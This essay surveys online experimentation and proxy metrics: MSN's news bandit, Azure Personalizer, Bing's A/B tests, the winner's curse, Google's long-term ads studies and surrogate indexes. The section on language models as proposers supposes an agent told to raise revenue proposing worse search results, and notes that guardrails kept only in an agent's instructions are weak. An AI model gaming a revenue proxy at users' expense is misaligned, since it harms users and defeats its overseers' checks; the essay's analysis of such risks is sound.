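The formulas assume that the log is correct and that visitors' behaviour doesn't change, so Agarwal and colleagues also checked the method against live data. On each of two days, they used that day's log to estimate the click rates of three simple policies, which always put the editors' first, second or third article in the top slot. The estimates were within 2.5% of precise measurements on a control group. That is good agreement, although these policies ignore the visitor and so are easier to evaluate than a personalized one.

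### What happened to clicks

MSN compared the Decision Service with the editors' ranking in ordinary A/B tests. On a part of the page called the Slate, the service raised the click-through rate by more than 25% over two weeks in December 2015. The gain varied with the news, from 18% on the worst day to 55% on the best. On another part, the Panel, the gain was 5.3%. MSN then made the service the default for all logged-in users.

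This is stronger evidence than LinUCB's 12.5%, since real visitors saw the stories the system had chosen. The baselines also differ, because LinUCB was compared with another algorithm and MSN's system with human editors, who showed all visitors the stories in the same order. Agarwal and colleagues estimate from the log that about half of the gain came from users' demographics and half from their reading history. Personalization therefore seems to have helped at MSN, whereas the simpler live system at Yahoo had gained nothing from it.

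To measure how fast the loop learns, they fed one day's records to an untrained policy. They estimated from the log that it overtook the editors' ranking after 65,000 visits and was 42% better by the end of the day. At 1,000 requests a second, 65,000 visits take about a minute. The policy would need longer on the live page, because the service learns nothing from a visit until the ten-minute timer has run out.

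The policy also goes out of date quickly. Agarwal and colleagues froze the policy trained on the first day and tested it on the next two. On the second day, its click rate was 73% of that of a policy trained that day. On the third day, the figure was 46%. The drop is steep, though three days in April are a small sample. A copy of the served model would be worth little to a competitor by the end of the week. Most of the system's value is in the loop, which keeps replacing the model without anyone having to notice that the news has changed.

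People still decide what the loop can do. Editors supply the pool, and they can lock a slot so the service can't fill it. MSN's software can also alter or reverse any of the service's choices afterwards, for instance to enforce a company rule. At first the editors locked the most important slots. Each time they released one, clicks and overall engagement rose significantly, so Agarwal and colleagues consider the locks a drawback. The locks limit the damage from the system's mistakes, but they also restrict the system to the parts of the page where it can help least.

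### When the log is wrong

Because the loop trains on its own log, a recording error can end up in the policy. The error can also go unnoticed, since the team would normally use the same log to evaluate the policy. Agarwal and colleagues say they built the service after seeing other projects fail in this way, and they reproduced several of the faults with MSN's data.

For the tests, they split a day's records by time, training a policy on the first 80% and testing it on the last 20%. During training, they estimated the policy's click rate by scoring each record before the policy learned from it. If the records are correct, this estimate should be close to the policy's click rate on the test records. With correct records, the click rate was 0.9 times the estimate. They attributed the shortfall to changes in the news during the day.

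One fault occurs when rewards arrive after different delays. Suppose the logging service passed on each click immediately but waited ten minutes before recording that a visitor had not clicked. If a new clickbait headline drew five quick clicks from its first 100 visitors, its click rate in the log would be 100% until the other 95 records arrived. A headline whose readers looked over the rest of the page first would get its clicks later and lack this early advantage. A system that updates every five minutes would promote the clickbait for its faster clicks, even if both headlines eventually got the same number.

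The ten-minute timer prevents this by holding every record for the same time, whether or not the user clicked. But clicks that come after the ten minutes count as zero. Agarwal and colleagues found that unequal delays inflated the estimated click rate by a factor of 1.3.

Logging the wrong probabilities causes larger errors. Suppose editors override the service on 10% of visits to put a breaking story on top, and the software logs the story as if the service had chosen it with probability 0.033. Counting the overrides and the service's random draws, the page shows the story on about 13% of visits. Each click on it should count 7.7 times but counts 30 times, so a story with a true click rate of 5% appears to have one of nearly 20%. In the simulation, which also assumed that editors override 10% of choices, the estimate from training was 3.0 times the click rate on the test records.

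The remedy is to log the service's choice and the probability of that choice before an editor can replace the story, so that the original choice stays on record. The estimates then describe how a policy would do on a page where editors sometimes intervene, as they do at MSN. This works as long as the editors' habits stay the same.

The largest error came from a leak. The simulation gave the learner an extra feature for each article, equal to 1 if the page had shown that article and 0 if it had not. That information doesn't exist when a policy has to choose, but it is easy to leave in a log by accident. A policy can exploit it by always picking the article marked 1. It then agrees with the log on every visit, and its expected score for a visitor is

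Σₐ p(a) · μ(x, a) / p(a) = Σₐ μ(x, a)

The policy's apparent click rate is the sum of the click rates of all the articles. If 10 articles each draw clicks from 4% of visitors, the policy appears to have a click rate of 40%, although no choice of articles could exceed 4%. Agarwal and colleagues found an estimate that was 8.7 times the click rate on the test records.

### When clicks are the wrong reward

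All three faults make the click rate estimated from the log differ from the real click rate. A live A/B test will expose them, because the click rate in the test won't match the estimate, and better engineering removes them.

A badly chosen reward is harder to detect than an error in the log. If visitors click on a misleading headline and regret it, every record can be correct and the estimate exact, and an A/B test that counts clicks will show the policy as an improvement. The timer corrects for unequal delays, which make clickbait look more popular than it is. But even with a perfect log, clickbait may get more clicks than it deserves, and the team would have to measure something other than clicks to correct this.

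In MSN's A/B tests, clicks rose while the number of sessions per user and the average session length held steady or improved. Bing's experimenters use metrics like sessions per user as an OEC, since people who find a site useful tend to come back. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that clicks were aligned with longer-term goals "in this case".

That is evidence against a large Goodhart effect on the Slate, and neither the Yahoo replay nor the Upworthy archive provides comparable evidence. If the service had gained clicks by misleading people, one would expect some of them to leave sooner or return less often. The bandit received no reward for return visits, so its training did not force this result.

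But Agarwal and colleagues don't give the size of the changes or their margins of error, so "held steady" could cover a small decline the test couldn't detect. They report the gain over two weeks, and readers may take longer to lose patience with a site. A long session can mean that a reader is well informed or that she is still looking for something worth reading.

As at Yahoo, part of the explanation may be that editors control the pool, since choosing the most clickable of some 20 approved articles is fairly mild optimization. If so, the result is weaker evidence about a system that chooses from millions of unreviewed items.

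If the session metrics had fallen and someone had suspected that the reward was at fault, MSN could have tried a different one without collecting new data. The log stores choices and probabilities separately from rewards, so an analyst can replace clicks with another measure the software recorded, such as reading time, and re-estimate how well every policy would perform.

### Azure Personalizer

Microsoft later offered its cloud customers a loop of the same design, called Azure Personalizer. Personalizer is built on Vowpal Wabbit, the open-source learning program that the Decision Service also used. According to Microsoft's *How Personalizer works*, a customer's application makes two calls. The Rank call sends the context and the possible actions, and returns one action. The Reward call reports how well that action turned out. Personalizer then retrains its model at an interval the customer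 sets.

According to Microsoft's *Personalizer terminology*, the reward is a number between 0 and 1 that the customer's business logic produces, such as 1 for a purchase and 0.2 for a click. Customers also set the exploration rate and the time to wait for a reward. If no reward arrives in time, Personalizer assigns a default, which is normally zero. Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop* adds that the service logs late rewards but doesn't learn from them. If a customer sets the wait too short, part of the delay problem returns, because Personalizer treats slow successes as failures.

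Customers who were wary of handing over their page could start in apprentice mode, in which Personalizer always returns the action the application would have chosen and learns to imitate it. Microsoft's *Personalizer frequently asked questions* gives a 60–80% match with the existing system as a realistic aim and says that apprentice mode never exceeds that system's performance, as one would expect of a bandit that can't explore. Even in normal operation, Personalizer needs a few thousand rewards before it ranks actions well.

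Personalizer automated one job that MSN's engineers had done by hand. How a policy learns depends on settings such as how strongly it reacts to each new record. MSN's team tuned these with the log. Personalizer had a feature called Auto-Optimize, still a preview version but switched on by default for new loops, which periodically searched for better settings and applied them without asking. Microsoft describes the procedure. The service takes about two weeks of past data, or more if the application has little traffic, and estimates the average reward that each group of settings would have earned. It adopts new settings if they meet two conditions:

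- their estimated average reward is higher than that of the current settings
- the lower end of their 95% confidence interval is higher than the lower end of the current settings' interval.

Microsoft calls the criteria strict and says they draw on research into Seldonian algorithms, a family of methods designed to keep the probability of undesirable behaviour below a chosen limit. But the criteria can still approve settings that are worse than the current ones. Suppose the current settings have an estimated reward of 0.30, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.32, and the new ones have 0.40, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.51. The new settings pass, although their true reward could be 0.29 while that of the current settings is 0.32. Searching through many settings also favours those that were lucky on the past data, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The documented conditions don't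 include an adjustment for the number of settings tried. Microsoft does warn that past data may not represent the future.

Auto-Optimize is an outer loop, but a narrower one than an A/B test of whole learners. It scores every candidate on past visits, so the scores leave out any effect a candidate would have on who comes back next week. It also takes the reward as given. If a shop wants satisfied customers but rewards clicks, Auto-Optimize will find settings that get more clicks, whether or not they satisfy customers.

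The software would accept any number between 0 and 1 as a reward, and Microsoft relied on advice to help developers choose a good one. It told them to try different rewards on past data and look for side effects, and to ask how a naive person might interpret the reward in a way that leads to bad results. In *Use cases for Personalizer*, Microsoft asked developers to consider whether exploration could cause harm, and what happens to people whose tastes differ from those of the majority. It also advised care with consequential or irreversible choices, which short-term rewards should not decide. This guidance is sensible and addresses the gap between clicks and what a publisher wants.

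Personalizer has been closed to new customers since 20 September 2023. That month, Microsoft's *Updates Archives* (2023) announced that the service would retire on 1 October 2026, and Microsoft's *Ending Support in 2026* lists the same date. The company recommends that existing customers move to learning-loop, an open-source replacement. All these notices were published in advance, and as of 7 October 2026 it is unconfirmed that the service closed on the planned date.

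## Bing's experimentation platform and the bug that raised revenue

The bandits at Yahoo and MSN choose among articles that editors have approved. The experimentation platform at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, chooses among versions of the product, such as a new ranking formula or a different ad layout. It follows the same loop as the news page's A/B tests. People propose a change, the software tests it, a fixed rule or a manager decides whether to ship it, and the next proposal has to beat whichever version is then in use.

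Bing had over 250 experiments running on a typical day, according to *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013). Almost every user was in about 15 of them at once, and the possible combinations gave 30 billion different versions of Bing. By 2020, when Kohavi, Tang and Xu published their textbook, Bing was running over 10,000 experiments a year. Running so many tests selects strongly for whatever the metrics measure, whether or not anyone intended it.

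### A bug that looked like a success

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, which made the bug one of the best changes Bing had ever tested by those measures. Bing's top executives had set two long-term goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to pursue them.

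Kohavi and colleagues attribute both gains to the bad results. When people don't find the answer, they rephrase the query and search again. They also click on ads more often, because the ads look more relevant next to bad results, and Bing earns more. The researchers expect both gains to be short-lived, because users would move to a competitor over time.

This is close to the causal form of Goodhart's law. People who like a search engine use it more, so a high number of queries is normally a sign of satisfied users. The bug instead raised the number of queries by breaking the results, which made users worse off. Nobody had selected the bug, and Bing did not adopt it. But a platform that shipped whatever earned the most per user would have kept it, and the next proposal would then have had to earn more per user than the broken version.

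### From queries to sessions

To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends when the user has been inactive for 30 minutes. The paper doesn't give the three factors for the buggy experiment, but invented figures show how the total can rise while people use Bing less:

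| | Existing version | Version with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Users per month | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sessions per user | 10 | 9.6 |
| Queries per session | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Queries per month | 20.0 million | 22.1 million |

The number of users can't serve as a metric in an A/B test, because the design of the test fixes how many people are in each group. (If the groups differ much from the planned sizes, the test probably has a bug.)

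A fall in queries per session may mean that people found the answer at once or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues would minimize the metric only when the user completes the task, which is hard to observe. Because of the same ambiguity, a company that buys ads to attract searchers might bid more for ads that lead to long sessions, and so pay extra to send people to pages that frustrate them.

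The remaining metric is sessions per user. Bing made it a key component of its OEC, alongside revenue and other measures, because satisfied users come back. In the invented figures, sessions per user fall by 4%, which is how the bug can be detected.

Sessions per user is still a proxy. Someone who gives up on a search and tries again an hour later adds a session, just like someone who returns with a new question. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but they had no good way to identify tasks.

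It is also a blunt instrument. The width of the confidence interval for a percentage change is roughly proportional to

CV / √n

where n is the number of users and CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For click-through rates, a longer test brings in more users and the interval narrows. For sessions per user, the CV grows as well, because over a month the gap widens between people who search every day and people who came once. Over 31 days at Bing, the two effects nearly cancelled, and the ratio changed by less than 10%. To detect a smaller change in sessions per user, Bing therefore has to put more users into the test each day, since waiting longer hardly helps.

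### The headline change

In 2012 a Bing employee suggested lengthening the titles of ads by adding the first line of the text below them. The idea sat at low priority for more than six months, until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, an alert for excessive revenue went off within hours of the test starting. These alerts usually indicate a serious fault, such as software that logs every payment twice or a page that shows only ads.

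Repeated tests over a long period confirmed that the gain was real this time. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the main user metrics did not get significantly worse.

On revenue alone, the bug looked more than twice as good as the headline change, so Bing had to measure something else about its users to tell a good change from a bad one. A small decline in user measures may have gone undetected with the headline change, as at MSN, but the 12% revenue gain is large enough to make that risk acceptable.

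Most decisions involve a trade-off. When Bing tested ads with extra links to parts of the advertiser's site, revenue rose but user metrics fell, probably because the links took up space on the page. Bing then showed fewer ads per query to free up the space. Kohavi reports that the revised version was neutral for users and still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year. The team used the user metrics to find a better design, which a simple rule for accepting or rejecting changes would not have produced.

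### The winner's curse

Even with a perfect metric, the measured gain from a winning test is larger on average than the true gain. This is the winner's curse, an instance of the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

Suppose that the true effects of a team's ideas on revenue follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1%, and that random noise in each test has a standard deviation of 0.2%. One idea shows a gain of 0.5%. That is 2.5 times the noise, so an ordinary significance test counts it as a clear win. The expected true gain is

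0.5% × 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.5% × 0.2 = 0.1%

The fraction is the share of the variation between test results that comes from real differences between ideas. Here it is one fifth, so the team should expect only a fifth of the gain it observed. A true gain of 0.5% would be five standard deviations above average, and a modest gain inflated by chance is much more common. The change also has about a 13% chance of doing harm.

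The error grows when a company adds up its wins. If this team runs 1,000 tests and ships every change with a significant gain (above 0.39%), it ships about 40. Their observed gains add up to about 19%, but their true gains total only about 4%. In *Winner's Curse*, Lee and Shen (2018) studied this problem at Airbnb and, according to *MUSE* (2025), proposed estimators that subtract the bias.

Another remedy is to shrink each result using the formula above. *Overcoming the winners curse* proves that, if the assumed distribution of true effects is correct, the shrunken estimates are right on average, even for the changes a company chose to launch.

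That condition is hard to meet. Under the normal distribution in the example, a true gain of 12% would be 120 standard deviations above average and would essentially never happen, but the headline change produced one. Real effects evidently include a few very large ones, and a team that shrank every result by four fifths would have discounted most of the gain from its best idea.

Large gains from small tests deserve much less trust. Kohavi (2022) discusses a published test with 80 users in each group that showed a statistically significant improvement of 337%. The test would have needed over 41,642 users in each group to detect a 10% improvement reliably. Perhaps one experiment in 10,000 at Bing improves a key metric by that much. Kohavi estimates that such a result has at least a 63% chance of being a false positive.

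The same bias affects the choice of a decision rule. A company might choose its OEC by checking which metric would have picked the most profitable changes in its past tests. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) warns that a rule can do well in this comparison because of chance correlations and then perform poorly in future tests.

### Stopping a test early

Early results are noisier than final ones, so stopping an experiment at a high point makes the winner's curse worse. Suppose the 0.2% noise in the example is the level after 21 days. After one day, with a twenty-first of the users, the noise is 0.92%. An observed gain of 1.8% would be barely significant, but the expected true gain would be only 0.02%.

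Checking a test's results every day makes false positives more common. If a change does nothing and a team checks the results daily for 20 days, the difference will look significant on at least one day in about a quarter of tests, instead of the intended 5%. A team that stops at the first significant gain will ship many useless changes. Upworthy's editors ran this risk because they stopped their tests when they were satisfied.

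Kohavi and colleagues found that early results also mislead people who are patient. They show a test in which both groups had the same version of the product. The result started well below zero because the first day happened to be bad, then climbed steadily for four days. As data accumulated, the average drifted back towards zero, where it stayed. A hopeful team seeing that climb in a test of a new feature might conclude that users were getting used to it and that the effect would soon turn positive.

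Stopping a losing test is less risky. Kohavi and colleagues couldn't find any experiment in which a significantly negative effect became significantly positive once users had learned the new feature. They recommend giving up on a change that is still significantly negative after a couple of weeks.

### What the defences miss

Guardrail metrics can block a change that raises revenue at the expense of users, but only if the harm is large enough to detect. Suppose a test can't detect a drop of less than 0.5% in sessions per user, and Bing ships 100 changes that each raise revenue but reduce sessions per user by 0.05%. Every change passes, and together they reduce sessions per user by about 5%. Choosing changes that raise revenue favours changes like these, because annoying users slightly is often an easy way to earn more. Guardrails also can't detect harm that appears only after the test ends,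 as it can with search ads.

To catch sudden damage, Bing's software e-mails the owners of experiments that perform badly and shuts down the worst ones automatically. But these alerts respond to the size of a change, so they can miss a modest error that looks like an improvement. In one experiment, Bing added code that ran whenever a user clicked on a search result. The code slowed the page slightly, yet clicks seemed to go up. Most browsers cancel unfinished messages when the user leaves a page, and Safari sometimes lost over half of the messages that report clicks. The delay gave these messages more time to arrive, so Bing recorded more clicks even though users weren't clicking more. Internet Explorer didn't cancel the messages, so a gain that appears only in other browsers is a sign of this error.

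Teams can check the platform with an A/A test, which gives both groups the same version and should find a significant difference only about 5% of the time. Kohavi and colleagues call it their most useful tool for finding faults. It can't reveal that a metric rewards the wrong thing, but it can reveal, for example, that one group still behaves differently because of an earlier experiment. One group of users who had a very bad experience because of a bug had not fully recovered three months later.

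Replication, or testing a winner again, removes the winner's curse if the team reports the second result whatever it shows. But if the metric is wrong, the second test will be wrong in the same way, just as the Bing bug would have raised revenue in every test.

Replication also needs a great many users. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse* (2026) reports eight large tests of four popular design ideas, such as rounded buttons and faster pages. The median test had 2.4 million users, enough to detect effects of 0.3% to 2.2% on the metrics chosen in advance, but still too few for revenue per user or the share of visitors who buy something. Most companies therefore can't reliably replicate a small revenue gain.

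A holdout group is a small share of users who get none of the changes a company ships over several months. Comparing them with everyone else measures the combined effect of the changes, so the company doesn't have to add up inflated wins. In the winner's curse example, a holdout would show a gain of about 4% instead of 19%. It could also reveal the loss of 5% of sessions that no single test detected. But like every other defence here, it detects only effects on what the company measures. It also can't identify which changes caused a loss, and the results come only after the changes have shipped.

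### Language models as proposers

People used to make the proposals in this loop. Several systems described in 2026 use language models to do part of this work, mostly for programs that rank videos and other recommendations.

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube that uses Google's Gemini models. Its two agents share a journal of past configurations and results. The offline agent proposes changes to the ranking model, writes the code, starts the training runs and scores the results on past data. The online agent ranks the candidates once a day, decides which ones go into live experiments and stops the unpromising ones. Together they replace the engineer who thinks of and builds each change and the person who decides which changes get live traffic. The paper reports several successful launches.

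The offline agent can also rewrite the reward that YouTube's ranking model learns from. It searches user logs for patterns, such as higher watch time on videos that people share, and builds new rewards from them. This pattern may arise because good videos attract both shares and long viewing, so a reward for sharing could promote videos that people share without watching. The live experiment is meant to catch such mistakes because it compares candidates on long-term business metrics, which the agent's instructions list in order of importance. The agents can change the proxy used in training, but they don't set the metrics used to choose between versions.

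The online agent's instructions also contain its guardrails, such as a 1% limit on the increase in a certain metric. A language model has to take this limit into account when it ranks the candidates, which is a weaker safeguard than a program that shuts down an experiment once the metric exceeds the limit.

*AgentX* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that takes over a similar range of work. Its agents generate hypotheses, modify production code, launch A/B tests and work out what caused the results. Another process uses the records of past runs to improve the agents. This outer loop selects for agents that make better proposals, in addition to the loop that selects better versions of the product.

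Other systems leave more to people. *AutoLR* (2026) automates the work up to evaluation on past data and prepares candidates for a launch review. Its long-term aim is to automate live tests and rollout too. In *MLE Agents* (2026), people set the objective, redirect the search when necessary, review the final model and control the live experiment. The agents still came up with ideas, including changes to the model's architecture that the team had never tried.

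The agent in *CORAL* (2026) repeatedly intervenes in a live recommender, observes the measured effects and adapts its next decision to them. The agent replaces the person who reads the result of one test and decides what to try next.

The winner's curse could get worse if proposals become easier to produce. If a company tests four times as many ideas and gives each a quarter of the users, the noise in the earlier example doubles to 0.4%. A measured gain of 1% is then as statistically significant as a measured gain of 0.5% was before, but the expected true gain falls from 0.1% to 0.06%. Bing can reduce this effect by running many tests on the same users at once.

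Automation may also remove a safeguard that no platform lists, which is that human engineers are unlikely to propose worse search results as a way to earn money. An agent told to raise revenue, with a journal that ranks Bing's buggy version first, would have a reason to propose something similar unless another metric counted against it. None of these papers reports such a case. But the live gain in *MLE Agents* was a 0.23% rise in search volume, and Bing's bug also raised the number of searches, so that figure alone isn't enough to conclude that the search results improved.

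## Google's search ads: effects that appear after the test ends

With search ads, harm often appears only after the test has ended, too late for guardrail metrics to catch it, because people learn from the ads they have seen. After clicking a few unhelpful ads, a user starts to skip even the good ones. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) calls this ads blindness. The opposite effect, ads sightedness, occurs when good experiences make people more willing to click.

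Because of ads blindness, short tests overstate the benefit of showing more ads. The blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022) explains that a search engine already shows the ads that fit a query best, so any additional ads fit less well and lower the average quality. During a two-week test, users still have the habits they formed when the ads were better.

Other products have the same problem. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) study user learning as one of several reasons the measured effect of a change can drift over time. Some users try a feature because it is new and then lose interest, while others need time to get used to it.

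### Measuring what users have learned

The obvious remedy is to run the test for several months. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why Google's search ads group found this insufficient. The immediate effect of showing more ads varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Learned effects are often much smaller, so even a slight drift in the immediate effect can hide them. The group found it basically impossible to correct for the drift with a statistical model, so they changed the design of the experiment:

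1. In a pre-period, both groups get the existing version. This A/A test checks that they behave alike.
2. In the treatment period, which can last several months, group A keeps the existing version and group B gets the new one.
3. In a post-period, both groups get the existing version again. Any difference in their behaviour now comes from what they experienced during the treatment period.

For Bing's experimenters, a difference between two groups with the same version was a fault to remove. In Google's post-period it is the result.

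With a post-period alone, the team learns nothing until the treatment is over, so Google added another experiment. Google identifies users by cookies, small files stored in the browser. Each day it shows the new version to a fresh random set of cookies from a large pool. The next day almost all of them return to the existing version and others take their place. So on any day two groups see the new version, one that has had it for weeks and one that is almost new to it. The difference between them shows how much users have learned so far. Hohnhold and colleagues call this the cookie cookie-day comparison.

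An invented example shows how these comparisons fit together. A search engine shows two ads per search and earns $1 per click. In 1,000 searches, users see 2,000 ads and click on 5% of them, which brings in $100. The team tests a version with three ads. The third ad is weaker, so the average click rate drops to 3.6%, but 3.6% of 3,000 ads is still 108 clicks. After months with the weaker ads, users become 10% less likely to click on any ad. Clicks per 1,000 searches are then:

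| Version shown | Users accustomed to two ads | Users accustomed to three ads |
|---|---|---|
| Two ads | 100 | 90 |
| Three ads | 108 | 97 |

A short test compares $108 with $100 and shows an 8% gain. The post-period compares $90 with $100, and the cookie-cookie-day method compares $97 with $108. Both measure the 10% learned loss. If the team ships the new version, revenue eventually falls from $100 to $97.

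Google could also follow the learning as it happened. In ten experiments that varied the number of ads or the way Google ranked them, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve:

learned change after t days = L · (1 − e^(−kt))

Here L is the final change and k is the learning rate, which was about the same in all ten experiments. A team that knows k can estimate L before users have finished learning. Suppose half of the learning in the invented example takes 45 days. On day 14 users are only 1.9% less likely to click, and the version with three ads still earns about 6% more. It starts to earn less than the existing version around day 88, long after most teams would have shipped it.

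These are averages over whole groups, so they can't distinguish a gradual change in everybody from a few people who suddenly stop clicking. People also delete cookies, and the cookies that survive for months may belong to unusual users. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that such a bias would not explain why the quality of the ads predicts the direction of the learning. They also found that stronger treatments produced larger effects, as we would expect if users were really learning.

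### The 50% cut

Each long-term study took about three months, which was too slow for routine decisions, so Hohnhold and colleagues built a model to predict the learned effect from ad relevance and the quality of the pages the ads link to, which a short test can measure. Google used the model to define an OEC for its ads that accounts for long-term effects.

The model is based on very few data points, one per study, and several of the studies tested similar changes. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that the usual check, testing the model on held-back data, can overstate its accuracy in this case because the held-back studies resemble those used to fit it. They kept the model simple for this reason. The model also doesn't cover changes to the page's design, whose effects on users they found much harder to predict.

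Google made two changes based on the findings. In 2011 it changed the formula that decides which ads appear and in what order, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It later cut the number of ads on mobile search by about 50% over two years.

The published evidence on the cut is incomplete. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, an essay that quotes the 2015 paper at length, reproduces its breakdown of revenue:

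revenue = users × tasks per user × queries per task × ads per query × clicks per ad × cost per click

Google halved the fourth factor and estimated that long-term revenue would still rise. The paper reports clicks per ad for one of the launches behind this cut, which Google extended to another 10% of traffic each week for ten weeks. Clicks per ad rose immediately because the remaining ads were better, then kept rising as users learned, for a total gain of at most about 20%.

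A 20% gain in clicks doesn't make up for showing half as many ads, so the essay infers that people must have searched much more, perhaps by 50–70%. That figure is weak because it compares the gain in clicks from a single launch with the reduction in ads from the whole series of launches, and assumes the price of a click stayed the same. Google's researchers reported no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or on tasks per user. It is well established that users learned to click more on better ads, but outsiders can't check the claim about revenue.

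### LinkedIn, Pandora and Facebook

LinkedIn used nearly the same method on its mobile news feed, where the normal spacing was one ad every six items. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) gave groups of about a million members each a fixed spacing of three to nine items for three months. For comparison, members of a much larger group saw the changed spacing in only 0.42% of cases and the normal one otherwise. LinkedIn could assign members by account instead of by cookie, so deleted cookies were not a problem.

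Members who were shown more ads again learned to click less. But the learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one, and more ads generally still meant more revenue after three months. A short test would therefore have got the direction right, unlike in Google's case. One reason may be that LinkedIn's experiment kept ad quality constant. If Google is right that people learn from quality, changing only the number of ads should produce less learning.

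The two companies' results also differ on whether people stay away. At LinkedIn, total interactions with the feed fell at once and then held steady, while the number of members who interacted at all kept changing over the three months. Daily users produce most of the interactions and adapt quickly. The slow change came from people who visit rarely and so have little effect on the total. Most of the long-term effects were still developing when the data ended, so the final loss could be larger.

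The music service Pandora found a clearer loss of listeners. According to *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, it varied how many audio ads 34 million people heard over 21 months, and each additional ad per hour reduced listening time by about 2%. About 41% of the decline came from people who had stopped listening altogether by the final month. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues note in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024) that a one-month test would have found only a third of the effect.

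The longest comparison comes from Facebook, which since 2013 has assigned a random 0.5% of new users to a holdout group that sees almost no ads. In 2022 Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people from this group and from Facebook's other users. They offered each person money to give up Facebook for a month, and told them that some of the offers would be honoured.

The median user without ads wanted $31.95 to leave Facebook for the month, and the median user with ads wanted $31.04. This difference is well within the margin of error, and the study would probably have detected one of $3.18 or more. Yet people with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so the ads would look harmful if Facebook judged them by time spent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trust the dollar valuations more, because ads may send people to other sites.

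This result doesn't directly contradict Google's, because Google measured whether people would click on ads in future, while Facebook's survey measured how much people value the service. The holdout also compares normal advertising with almost none, so it doesn't show whether half as many ads would be better.

The survey also reached only people who had used Facebook in the past month, through an invitation in their feed, so the group with ads left out anyone the ads had driven away. Pandora's results suggest that such people can account for much of the harm. Five of the seven authors worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, during the research, though the design is public and the payments were real.

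Other evidence suggests that showing fewer ads doesn't always please users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a field experiment by Sahni and Zhang in which one group on a search engine saw 17% fewer ads. The users who saw more ads expressed higher satisfaction. Ads can be useful to someone who wants to buy something, which fits Google's view that the quality of ads matters more than their number.

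These experiments all compare people within one service, so they miss effects that reach both groups. If ads make readers less likely to share links with friends, for example, both groups get fewer visitors. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* reports a 2017 experiment that switched ads on and off across the author's entire website in random two-day blocks. It estimates that showing ads to everyone would reduce traffic by 14%. A small site with one kind of reader is a poor guide to Google, but this design can measure shared effects that Google's cookie-based experiments cannot.

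### Proxies for long-term outcomes

Google's quality model is an example of a wider approach. A company has a long-term outcome it cares about, often called the north star metric, and looks for short-term measures that predict it. One common method is the surrogate index:

1. Take past users for whom both the early behaviour S and the later outcome Y are known, and fit a function h(S) that predicts Y.
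2. In a new test, record S for each user and calculate h(S).
3. Estimate the long-term effect as the average of h(S) in group B minus the average in group A.

This works if the new version affects Y only in ways that S captures, and if h still describes how S and Y are related.

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked the method against past tests at Netflix. For 1,098 versions from those tests, they used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict the effect on that same outcome at day 63. The predicted and measured effects led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

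That figure makes the index look better than it is, because if one version in ten is a winner, a method that never found any winner would agree 90% of the time. The index found only 65% of the versions that the 63-day results would have launched, which is a more informative measure. Zhang and colleagues also give a figure of 79%, which *PROXIMA* (2026) interprets as precision, the share of the index's winners that were still winners on day 63. On that reading, about one in five launches would not have been a clear win. Even 63 days is short compared with Pandora's 21 months.

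The function h can also mislead because it describes differences between people. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) gives an example from streaming. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. A feature that gets people to watch more doesn't give them free time, so h overstates how many subscribers the feature will keep, which is an example of causal Goodhart.

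The proxy can move in the opposite direction from the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose a service has 800 loyal subscribers who watch 20 hours a month and never cancel, and 200 wavering ones who watch 5 hours. A new feature raises the loyal group's viewing to 21 hours and lowers the wavering group's to 4.5. Average viewing rises from 17 to 17.7 hours, but if cancellations in the wavering group go from 20% to 24%, the service loses 48 subscribers instead of 40. *PROXIMA*, a method for auditing proxies, looks for groups of users like this one, in which a proxy fails although it does well overall.

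Differences between experiments are better evidence for choosing a proxy than differences between people. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses a company's archive of A/B tests to learn which short-term effects went with which long-term effects. Random assignment in each test removes the influence of free time. Netflix used this approach to build a new proxy, a weighted sum of several metrics. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Netflix then compared the new and old proxies on 123 past tests and found that launches based on the new one would have added more to its north star. By early 2025, Netflix had computed the new proxy for 257 tests.

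### When a good proxy stops working

A proxy fitted to past tests remains reliable as long as new changes affect the proxy and the outcome in about the same proportions as the old ones did. Netflix tried to meet this condition by choosing past tests that resembled the future ones, such as tests of improvements to its recommendation algorithm, and Google met it by leaving page design out of its model.

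Optimization weakens this condition because teams look for whatever raises the new proxy. Suppose that in a hundred past tests, each 1% gain in viewing hours came with a 0.3% gain in subscribers retained. After the company starts using viewing hours to decide launches, a team finds that starting the next episode automatically adds 5% to hours. If no past test included such a feature, the archive contains no evidence on whether hours added this way improve retention. The predicted 1.5% gain in subscribers retained is then an extrapolation, and checking the proxy against past tests would not have shown if it was wrong.

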